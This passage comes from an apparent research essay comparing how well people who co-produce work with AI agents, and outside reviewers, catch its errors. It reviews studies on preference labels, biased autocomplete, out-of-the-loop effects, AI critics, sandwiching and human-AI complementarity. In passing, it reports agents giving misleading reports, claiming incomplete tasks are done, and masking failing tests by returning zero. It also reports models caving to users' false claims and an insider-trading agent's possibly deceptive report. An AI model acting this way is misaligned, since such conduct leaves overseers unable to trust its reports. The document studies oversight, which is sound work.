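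Forty short ideas about other people's problems are easy to mix up after a week. A programmer who reviews her function the same afternoon will remember far more. But the participants had unusually clear boundaries to remember, since the chatbot was either available or locked. During forty minutes of steering, the programmer and the agent build on each other's suggestions, and there may be no clear moment when an idea became hers. Zindulka and colleagues did not test programming, so we can only guess how much better or worse programmers would do.

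### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also lose track of a decision within seconds. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) looked for the choice blindness that the experiments with disguised arguments relied on, but in a task that developers use to train AI models. People read two responses from an AI and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then train the AI to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

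Fifty people each made 20 of these comparisons. After each of 10 comparisons, a new page showed a response labeled as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of these pages, the response was actually the one they had rejected. In 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%), the explanation did not mention that anything was wrong. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected.

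However, not objecting is different from being fooled. The explanations from the swapped trials fell into four groups.

| What the explanation contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fitted the response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Remarks too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

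Only the 21% are clear cases of people adopting a choice they had not made. Those whose reasons fitted their real choice may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Others may have noticed the swap but not said so, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of it, including those who mentioned it only in a final questionnaire. AI models sorted the explanations into these groups, and the results were then checked manually.

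Because the swaps came after people had chosen, they show that a person's later explanation is poor evidence that the stored label matches her choice. They don't show that the choices were careless. If the software recorded the wrong response, she might well defend it. Wu mentions one such fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of ratings. People found the bug only months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

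Many of the preferences were probably weak to begin with. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time (guessing would give 50%), so many pairs may have had no clearly better response. The programmer would surely notice if someone replaced her function with the version that rounds each item separately, because she rejected that version for a reason. But she might not notice a switch between two versions that had seemed equally good.

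Wrong labels do the most harm in these close cases. Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels on comparisons used to train reward models. Reversing 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the training signal when they came from the closest pairs, but left it largely intact when they came from the clearest. A moderate share of wrong labels would be hard to detect with ordinary quality checks. When a random 10% were reversed, the smaller of the two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy in ranking test pairs.

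When half of the labels were reversed at random, picking the response the reward model scored highest, from up to 64, was no better than picking at random. The highest score still rose with the number of responses. The labels were reversed artificially, so the experiment measures how much damage wrong labels do but not how many real labels are wrong.

Having AI judges make the comparisons would only partly solve the problem. Wu also calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake, but they could look back at their earlier answer in the conversation. When that answer contained only the choice, without any reasons, some models did much worse. DeepSeek-R1, for example, accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. Many models also correctly identified their choice but gave it up once the user disagreed.

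### Who gets the credit

People may also not credit the AI even when they clearly remember what it contributed. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards each from New York. They wrote one themselves, made small edits to an AI draft for another, chose a third from three AI texts, and received the last fully written by the AI. They then posted the cards on a website with an empty author field.

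Most participants felt that the three AI-assisted cards belonged more to the AI than to them. Yet for each of these cards, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author. They probably didn't forget the AI's role, because they filled in the author field while still doing the task. Some participants described the AI as a tool, and one said that people would take offence at a card its sender "couldn't be bothered" to write.

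In a second study with 96 people, Draxler and colleagues replaced the empty field with a menu that included the AI, and 71 people named it. When participants believed that a human ghostwriter had written the card, 79 credited a human writer. The menu probably explains much of why more people named the AI, though the second study also differed in other ways, such as not allowing anyone to edit the text or choose between versions.

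An author's statement about AI use can therefore be wrong because she has forgotten what the AI did or because she doesn't think it worth mentioning. A well-designed form can help with the second problem but not the first, since someone who believes an idea was hers will leave the AI out however carefully the form is worded.

### Opinions that change while writing

An AI can change what a writer thinks, as well as supply ideas that she later takes for her own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their text. For half of these people, the researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half,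 that it is bad.

People who wrote their posts with the slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among those who finished fastest, but it also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on about five sentences.

When surveyed afterwards about their own opinion, 45% of participants who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The average shift was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction.

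Few people noticed the slant. Of those whose earlier opinion the assistant supported, only 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Of those it contradicted, 30% did. (The researchers asked about earlier opinions only at the end, to avoid committing people to a view, so these groups are approximate.)

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the assistant simply persuaded people with good arguments, because the posts leaned towards its view from the first sentence instead of drifting towards it as they went on. Another possibility is that people infer their opinions partly from what they do, so someone who has just written three sentences praising social media concludes that she likes it.

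Later experiments suggest that explanation is incomplete. In a study published in 2026, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues tested more than 2,500 people on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who wrote with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without it. The shift also appeared in people who had accepted none of its suggestions, and so had no borrowed sentences to infer an opinion from. They had still read the suggestions, so the arguments may have had more influence than the 2023 results implied.

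PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that suggestions appearing as people wrote moved their views more than the same arguments in a fixed list. Reading the arguments therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole shift. This is one of the few results that bear directly on the difference between a co-producer and an outside reviewer, because the people given the list were in roughly the position of a reviewer who reads the arguments but has no part in writing them.

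The researchers told some participants before writing that the AI would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Naaman says that "nothing helped" and that people's attitudes still shifted. A warning is hard to use if the suggestions look fair, and Science News reports that about three-quarters of the people who had AI help called them reasonable and balanced.

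### A standard the AI helped to set

People check a piece of work by comparing it with their idea of what it should be. If the AI helped to form that idea, the work and the standard may be wrong in the same way. For example, an analyst might draft a briefing on school testing with a biased assistant and come to think that the case against testing is stronger than she used to believe. When she reviewed the briefing for balance, its one-sided passages would look about right to her. This could happen even if she read every word carefully, wasn't lenient towards her own work and didn't trust the AI too much.

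An outside reviewer should be better able to judge the work, since she brings a standard she formed elsewhere. She can lose this advantage if she forms her standard with the same model, or if the analyst gives her a list of criteria that the assistant drafted.

The evidence for this danger is indirect. The researchers deliberately gave their assistants a strong slant, while an ordinary model's leanings may be weaker or vary from topic to topic. They measured opinions on contested issues soon after the writing, and did not ask anyone to look for faults in the finished text. A change of mind can also be an improvement. If the agent had pointed out that customers sometimes return an order in two parcels, the programmer's standard would have become more accurate.

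The influence extends beyond politics. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Working with the AI also made their own judgements more biased. This task is closer to checking work than an opinion survey is, because each set of faces had a right answer.

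A written requirement should be harder to shift than an impression of a face or a view on the death penalty, because the programmer can look up the shop's rule on discount codes. The risk is greater when the standard exists mostly in the reviewer's head, as when she judges whether a summary is fair or a research result is convincing.

### Aiming extra checks

A co-producer with limited time might want to concentrate on the AI's contributions, even if the AI is no less reliable than she is. She has at least thought through most of her own ideas, but she may have accepted some of the AI's with barely a glance.

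The figures from Zindulka and colleagues give a rough idea of how well a writer could pick out an AI's ideas from memory in order to check them more closely. Suppose she wrote every sentence of a long report herself, but half of its 100 ideas came from an AI. If her memory is like that of their participants, a week later she will attribute about 23 of the ideas to the AI, of which 19 are the AI's and four are her own. If she looks more closely at only those 23, she will miss 31 of the AI's 50 ideas. This is still better than picking 23 ideas at random, which would include only 11 or 12 of the AI's.

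She may also judge the other 31 too gently. In the experiments with disguised arguments, people caught far more wrong answers when they believed the argument was someone else's. If she mistakes the AI's idea for her own, she loses that extra severity when judging it. She might also judge her own ideas more harshly if she credits them to the AI. No experiment has yet combined the two effects by letting people forget who contributed what and then asking them to find the errors.

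Disclosures made from memory will be wrong for the same reasons. Zindulka and colleagues note that journals and courts sometimes ask authors to declare how they used AI months after the work was done. By then, an honest author may claim some of the AI's ideas and credit it with some of her own. In the experiment, when the AI had written the sentences expressing people's own ideas, they credited it with 36% of those ideas. An outside reviewer who relies on such a declaration will scrutinize the wrong parts of the work. Automatic records of who wrote what would avoid many of these mistakes, though they capture typed text better than the origin of an idea.

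### The reviewer who checks everything

A reviewer who checks everything doesn't need to know who contributed what. The double refund is a bug no matter who suggested running the function for each parcel. An outside reviewer can find it even though she usually has no memory of how the work came about. So a co-producer who forgets which ideas were the AI's mostly loses an advantage she might have had over an outsider, and forgetting doesn't by itself make her the worse checker.

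This objection is convincing for one short function. The programmer can, and probably should, test every rule in it without asking whose rule it was. The objection is less convincing for larger pieces of work, where line-by-line review can't keep up with agents, as most developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* agreed. People who can't read everything closely have to choose what to check, and accurately remembering which parts they never really considered would help them choose well.

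Checking everything also doesn't tell a reviewer whether her standard is right. If the programmer wrongly believes that the shop wants a postage refund for every parcel, and has forgotten that the agent suggested it, she can reread every line and find no error, because the code does what she believes the shop wants. Comparing the function with the shop's written refund policy would expose the mistake, unless someone drafted the policy with the same agent.

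## What a co-producer knows that an outside reviewer does not

The four-premise argument against the co-producer fails if what she learns by taking part makes up for having already missed the errors once. After her forty minutes, the programmer knows what the function is for, which versions she rejected and why, and which parts gave the agent trouble before the tests passed. Little of this appears in the finished code, so an outside reviewer may be able to learn it only by asking her.

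### Errors that only one of them can see

Suppose the agent, while fixing something else in its last edit, goes back to rounding each item separately. Both ways of rounding are common, so a colleague who sees only the finished function has no reason to object, but the programmer does because she rejected that version half an hour ago.

However, she may be less likely than an outside reviewer to notice the double postage refund. She assumes that every return arrives in one parcel, so the code looks right to her. A colleague who used to work in the warehouse and has seen orders come back in two parcels might spot the problem on his first reading.

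Knowing the history can also reveal omissions, like the seven that all of Litvak's AI reviewers missed. A psychologist who had excluded thirty participants would have a good chance of noticing that an AI's draft of her methods section didn't mention the exclusions, while the section would look complete to a stranger. This works only for things she already knew, so it doesn't help the programmer with the second parcel.

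*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a reviewer loses by not knowing what the code should do, though its reviewers were AI models. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug per function. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as mishandling the century rule for leap years, Claude caught all five on every run. In another experiment, four models had no specification to check against, and recognising the bugs required knowledge of the particular field. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the rule was.

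Five functions is a very small sample, and a human colleague would know more about the business than a model that sees only the code. But even a reviewer who is skilled at reading code can't learn from it what the shop has promised its customers.

A written specification can supply some of this knowledge. The same paper describes a test in which the reviewing model did well because it compared the code with its docstring, a short description of what a function does. If the programmer writes "round the total, not each item" above her function, her colleague can catch the agent's change too, so part of her advantage exists only because such requirements were not written down.

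Developers seem to use their knowledge of what they intended. Wu and colleagues' respondents most often said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction (65%). About half said they step in when it changes more than they asked for, and only 34% when it is about to run a risky command. We can't tell from these answers how many misunderstandings the developers missed.

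### Why the advantage shrinks before the final check

The programmer uses her knowledge as she works, so by the final check she has already removed many of the errors it lets her see.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's first version contains 100 errors. Thirty are visible only to someone who knows the programmer's intent, another 30 only to someone who doesn't share her assumptions, and the remaining 40 to either person. On each reading, a checker catches 80% of the errors they can see.

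| | Only she can see | Only an outsider can see | Either can see | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the first version | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Errors left after she steers the agent | 6 | 30 | 8 | 44 |
| Errors she catches at the final check | 4.8 | 0 | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| Errors an outsider catches at the final check | 0 | 24 | 6.4 | 30.4 |

On the first version, she and the outsider would each catch 56 errors. At the final check, he catches almost three times as many as she does, although she knows at least as much as before. But along the way she removed 24 errors of a kind he could never have found, so the example is not a reason to keep her out of the work.

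She regains her advantage if the code changes after she last read it. Each new error that only she can see adds 0.8 to the number she is expected to catch and nothing to the outsider's, so she would match the outsider if the agent's last edit added 24 such errors. The example favors her in one respect, since it ignores her tendency to miss the same errors twice.

A co-producer is therefore best suited to be the final checker when she directed the work but has not yet read it. In that case, though, she knows little about what the agent did along the way.

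### The out-of-the-loop problem

Research on aircraft and industrial plants suggests that this drawback can be serious. People who only watch an automatic system tend to lose track of what it is doing and do worse when they have to step in. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how operators in industrial plants gain this kind of knowledge. An operator who runs a process by hand keeps her conclusions in mind rather than the raw readings. For example, she knows what the process will probably do next and what she will do about it. This knowledge takes time to build up, so some operators came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has only been monitoring has to act on very little information until she has had time to check and think.

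Monitoring is also hard to keep up. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task automated by an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a decision. After the system failed, they measured how quickly people made decisions and their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what it meant. Low awareness went with slower decisions. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss was most likely caused by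 the shift from active to passive processing of information.

On this evidence, a programmer who keeps correcting the agent should be better prepared to take over than one who watches it work. But a later experiment found that taking part doesn't always improve understanding. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. The experiment covered ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

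Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked about the state of the task.

Students recovered better from failures if they had been handling boxes one at a time than if they had been lining them up in advance for the computer. Kaber and Endsley think that planning ahead distracted students from what was happening at that moment. But students understood the state of the task better when they did not have to choose the strategy alone. They understood it better even under full automation than when they did everything by hand, probably because choosing a strategy took time they needed to look at the boxes.

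A person directing an agent is rather like the students who lined up boxes for the computer. She writes a request, the agent carries it out, and she starts thinking about the next one.

Taking part may also sharpen her attention only to the parts she worked on. Bainbridge observed that operators who control a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they work with, but may be just as poor as people who only monitor it at noticing changes in other variables. The programmer worked on discounts and rounding, so she would probably notice if either went wrong, but she might miss an error in postage, which she never worked on.

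The comparison with an outside reviewer is even weaker. Operators and pilots monitor a system that keeps changing and may have seconds to act, while a reviewer has time to read a refund function twice, run it and test it on an unusual order. These experiments are evidence that active participants do better than passive ones, but an outsider who tests the code is also active.

### Taking part without understanding

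Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents turn their users into passive monitors. A user has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's actions, judging its output and anticipating what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than she can read them, so she starts approving requests without close attention and falls back on shortcuts.

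They cite, for example, research on experienced developers who trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These developers had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review". A person in that position has taken part in the work, but her knowledge of it is closer to a monitor's. She may not realise this, since Dissanayake and colleagues found in interviews that people often don't notice when their oversight lapses.

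Some of what the programmer thinks she knows may also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give misleading accounts of their reasoning and write reports that conceal failures. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 41% often saw agents report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. If she has only the agent's explanation of why it handled postage as it did, she has an advantage over an outsider only if that explanation is true.

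Automation can hide a fault without reporting anything false. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine so well that the pilot didn't know about the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate. Similarly, a coding agent might make a failing test pass by changing the code to return zero whenever a calculation fails. The programmer would see a problem disappear, and might remember that part of the work as going well.

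Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research, much of it on how people's skills and critical thinking decline with long use of AI. The paper supports the claim that directing an agent can leave someone with a poor understanding of the result, but it doesn't show that they understand it less well than someone who had no part in producing it.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, makes a related argument about safety engineers, who have to think of everything that could go wrong with a product. Siddique's example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI's draft might list mechanical failures and collisions but miss the dangers that arise when a resident has dementia. Engineers who start from the draft could overlook those dangers for four reasons:

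- The draft shapes their idea of what counts as a hazard.
- They spend their time checking the hazards on the list, which leaves less for finding others.
- They doubt a hazard they thought of themselves if the AI didn't mention it.
- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

In Siddique's model these four effects multiply. If each one left engineers with 80% of their ability to find the missing hazards (an invented figure), together they would leave them with about 41% (0.8⁴). The model is theoretical, and even its figure of 60% to 70% for the share of engineers' effort spent checking the AI's work is Siddique's own estimate.

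The argument does show a weakness in the co-producer's knowledge of rejected options. She can explain why she turned down three designs, but if the agent proposed all three, she may never have thought of a fourth. However, the AI's analysis should similarly narrow the thinking of anyone who reads it before doing their own, including an outside reviewer who starts with the finished draft.

### How hard outside review is

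A co-producer with patchy knowledge could still be a better checker than an outsider if outsiders find AI-written work very hard to judge. Surveys show that reviewing agents' code is hard. Developers struggle with plausible-looking code and with the amount of it, and Wu and colleagues report that 55% find large or multi-file changes difficult to review. Understanding and reviewing code they had not written was very or extremely demanding for 59%.

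These figures are weak evidence that outsiders have a harder time, because everyone in the survey used coding agents, and many were probably describing code they had directed an agent to write. Half also agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Many people who direct an agent seem to still have the outsider's basic problem of making sense of code they didn't write.

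Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked more directly what reviewers need in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. They asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching survey questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written mainly by AI.

| What reviewers said | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| They have checked enough once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
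| They have checked enough once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They block a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They ask the author, or the person who prompted the AI, to clarify difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| A clear statement of intent and constraints is among the most useful things to have at the start | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| So is a summary of what the AI wrote and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
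| So is a statement by someone that they can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

A co-producer could know much of what reviewers lack. Of the 158 respondents who said AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing project context and 29.7% mentioned unclear intent or doubts about whether any person understood the change. One complained that there is "no author intent to appeal to".

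Somebody usually prompted the AI, though, and reviewers were less inclined to ask that person for clarification than to ask a human author. Rahman and colleagues take this to mean that reviewers think the prompter can take responsibility for the change but can't necessarily explain it. If the reviewers are right, many co-producers lack the knowledge that would make them better checkers.

The survey recorded what reviewers say they do, and they may be less strict when they have twenty changes waiting. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labeling the author as human or AI made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A co-producer's knowledge might therefore be most useful on complex changes, though she is also least likely to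 have fully followed those.

### Studies that compare the two

No published experiment appears to have given the same AI-made outputs, with known errors, both to people who helped make them and to people who did not. The closest studies either test only one group or compare the two groups' opinions instead of the errors they find.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) tested co-producers by inserting small, realistic bugs into code that students had prompted an AI to write, and analysed 2,636 sessions of classroom work. The students received feedback along with the bugs, so the study is better evidence of how they repaired faulty code than of whether they would have noticed the faults unaided.

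The 24 participants in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) were all outside reviewers. They judged 15 ChatGPT answers to reasoning questions, and seven of the answers contained planted errors. We would learn little from comparing their catch rate with the students' results, because spotting a flaw in a paragraph of reasoning is a different task from repairing a program.

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) found that people who had used text summarisation models judged the models' performance differently from people who had not. In a separate crossword task, users found one model clearly more helpful than the others, but it improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and they did worse with it on another. This suggests that people can misjudge an AI they have just worked with, although the models were far weaker than today's.

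*Online vs Offline* (2024) found that outsiders' ratings of chatbots designed to be empathetic did not match well with the ratings of people who had talked to them. It recommends relying on participants' ratings. That makes sense for empathy, since the person in a conversation is the best judge of how it felt, but not for judging whether a refund is correct.

A test could pair each co-producer with an outsider of similar skill and have both check the same final version. The result would depend heavily on where the errors came from. The co-producer is at a disadvantage with errors that arose during the work, because she already failed to catch them while steering it. If researchers planted new errors after she finished, she might notice them more easily than a stranger would, as people did when a computer program altered words in passages they had written. Giving a third group, also outsiders,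 her instructions and the versions she rejected would show how much of her advantage she could pass on to others.

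## Judging AI outputs with an AI's help

An outside reviewer lacks the programmer's knowledge of the refund function, so he may turn to an AI for help. If a colleague approves the function after checking a second model's list of suspected bugs, his verdict is also co-produced with an AI.

Having a person judge AI outputs with a model's help is worth the time only if the person's judgement adds something. If the person would have approved whatever the model approved, asking the model alone would have been faster.

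### AI critique

In AI critique, a model lists the faults in an output and a person uses the list to judge it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe an early version built at OpenAI, called CriticGPT. It worked as follows:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review.
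2. They then ranked several AI-written critiques of the altered code.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic.
4. Reviewers received code with the critic's comments already filled in. They could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own.

In the last step, the reviewer's judgement starts to depend on the AI. He can check a false comment by looking at the line it refers to, but when the critic misses a bug, he has no comment to check. Reviewers often deleted comments and less often added new ones. With the critic's help, they wrote much more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone, but no more comprehensive than the critic's own. They mainly removed invented bugs and trivial complaints, and did little to increase the share of bugs caught.

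AI critics are still worth using. Without help, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each short piece of code and caught fewer of the inserted bugs than the AI critic did. Review that slow is also hard to scale, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

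The OpenAI study also provides a little direct evidence on self-review. The critiques that contractors ranked included their own description of the bug, which they typically rated higher than independent raters did. McAleese and colleagues therefore did not let anyone rate their own critiques in the final evaluation.

Reviewers who share an AI critic may also stop being independent of one another. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI critique to rate a submission to a machine-learning conference, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings per set are too few to show which set was better, but an editor could easily mistake the first set for four independent opinions that agree.

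People can also check an AI's verdicts directly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, their checking would improve overall accuracy only if the AI judge were wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. With a more accurate judge, checking might still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

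### Sandwiching

Sandwiching tests whether non-experts with AI help can match experts:

1. Researchers choose a task that the model can do and experts can judge, but that non-experts can't judge unaided.
2. The non-experts supervise the model, using the oversight method under test and no help from the experts.
3. The experts evaluate the result.
4. The researchers compare it with what expert supervision achieves.

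If non-experts judge 50% of answers correctly alone and 70% with the AI, while experts judge 90% correctly, the AI's help has closed half of the gap between non-experts and experts. But if the model's own answers are right 80% of the time, the non-experts would have done better by accepting all of them, so the test also has to measure the model's score.

In the second step, the non-expert starts to depend on the AI as soon as she has to accept a statement she can't check. The experts can measure how often her trust was misplaced. Nobody will be able to measure this when people supervise an AI on work that no expert can judge, so sandwiching can test an oversight method but can't replace one.

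The non-expert in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) also differs from the expert in having co-produced the work. She has an idea for a piece of software but can't fully specify it or verify the result, and she helps to write the document that the expert evaluates once it is finished. If she overlooks a fault, it may be because she lacks expertise or because she took part in the writing. A group of non-experts who saw only the finished document would help to separate the two explanations.

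According to McAleese and colleagues, an early experiment of this type found that people working with a model did better on exam questions and reading comprehension than either people alone or the model alone. Doing better than the model is much harder now.

### Two kinds of help for 416 raters

Complementarity means that human and AI judgements combined are more accurate than the better of the two alone. It requires that people and models make different mistakes, and that there is a way to combine their judgements that makes use of those differences.

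In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for complementarity on 3,957 items with known answers. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers had reviewed more than forty datasets to find suitable items, and they most often rejected a dataset because models already did too well on it.

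The 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item without help, three with top-N assistance and three with iterative subtask delegation. Each group's most common answer counted as its verdict.

In top-N assistance, Claude Sonnet produces its three most likely answers with a short reason for each. The rater sees them in random order, without the model's confidence, and gives a final answer. Seeing alternatives is meant to help her notice when the model's top answer is wrong. Her judgement depends on the AI from the moment she reads the list, because the list suggests which answers deserve her attention.

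Iterative subtask delegation splits a question into smaller ones, an idea it shares with iterated amplification:

1. Gemini states the aim of the task and divides it into subtasks.
2. It answers each subtask several times and uses the agreement between its answers as a measure of confidence.
3. It fills in the answers it is confident about, which the rater can edit, and leaves the others to her.
4. It divides unresolved subtasks further, or combines the answers into a final response for her to review.

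Here the dependence begins in the first step, before the rater has judged anything, because the model decides which smaller questions matter.

| | All items | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-N, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtask delegation, compared with Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

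Top-N assistance seems to make almost no difference to overall accuracy, but this is because two large changes nearly cancel. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items and right on 65.3%:

- Items Sonnet got wrong: 34.7% × −16.1 points = −5.6 points
- Items Sonnet got right: 65.3% × 7.3 points = +4.8 points
- Overall: −0.8 points, from 62.5% to 61.7%

With subtask delegation, the same calculation gives a loss of about 5.3 points and a gain of about 7.3. Overall accuracy therefore rose by two points, even though people corrected fewer of Gemini's errors.

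For oversight, the losses matter more than the gains, because a person who already has the model's answer adds value mainly by correcting its errors. Unaided raters were right and Sonnet wrong on about 12.7% of all items. With top-N assistance, this share fell to about 7.1% (34.7% × 20.6%), a loss of more than two-fifths of these potential corrections.

Shi and colleagues call these "observational condition comparisons, not identified causal effects". They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the assisted raters may have differed from the unaided ones. But if the assisted raters had been less able, they would probably also have done worse on the items the model got right, and they did better on those. The help therefore likely caused much of the change, though this isn't proven.

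Neither assistant could search the web, while the models in the comparison could on two of the eight datasets. On one of these, a set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with top-N assistance. Some raters may have copied mistakes that the assistant would not have made with a search engine.

### How raters came to share the model's errors

Showing raters alternatives did little to help them find the right answer. When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the items about preferred replies. Picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time. The raters did not know which answer Sonnet favoured, so they were not deferring to its ranking. Either Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer were more convincing, or people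 also find that answer tempting.

In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The dataset labels the report as not deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet offered a reason for each answer, and all three assisted raters called the report deceptive, with less confidence than the unaided raters had in the opposite answer. (The label is debatable, since the agent also denied acting directly on the tips.)

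Subtask delegation often left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

But not every assisted error came from copying the model's conclusion. One question asked for a Danish film director, whom Gemini identified correctly when it answered alone. The raters saw facts that Gemini had filled in along the way, but not that answer. Each started from a different fact and named a different wrong director.

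The household robot results show how AI help could weaken a safety check. On detailed plans that the robot should have refused, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with top-N assistance and to 84.9% with subtask delegation, while on safe plans it rose. The assisted raters therefore refused both kinds of plan less often, as a lenient co-producer would, although they had only judged the plans with an AI's help.

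An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a milder version of the problem. It gave people a model's two most likely answers to the questions where the model was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, they had no significant gain but did not get worse. Subtask delegation did not help people detect deception in the same study, apparently because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about instead of whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested two oversight protocols and also found it hard to help judges who can see the output of an AI that is usually right.

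### Choosing between the human's answer and the model's

An overseer could collect people's unaided answers instead of helping them, and use those answers only where they are better than the model's. Shi and colleagues' data include many cases where this could improve the results.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Unaided people wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

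Someone who always knew which answer to trust would be right on 78.0% of the items (65.3% + 12.7%). That is probably more than any real method could reach. Many items had only a few possible answers, so some of the 12.7% must be lucky guesses, which nobody could know in advance to trust.

Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing between a human's answer and a model's. One rule takes the answer given with more confidence, and another uses the human's answer when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human–model pairings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better. Some rules helped slightly. On the test items, combining unaided people with Sonnet raised accuracy from 67.0%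 to about 68%, but perfect choices would have raised it to 79.1%.

The rules recovered so little because confidence is a poor guide to which answer is correct. Between a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one, Sonnet was more confident in the correct one about 73% of the time and Gemini 68%. Agreement among the human raters favored the correct answer 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

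Models can also be consistently wrong. On 39 household tasks that the robot should have refused, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule based on agreement kept Sonnet's answer. A rule can correct more of these cases by choosing the human's answer more often, but it then also replaces more of the model's correct answers with wrong human ones. One rule instead always chose Gemini's answer and missed all 418 available corrections.

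### Showing evidence without a verdict

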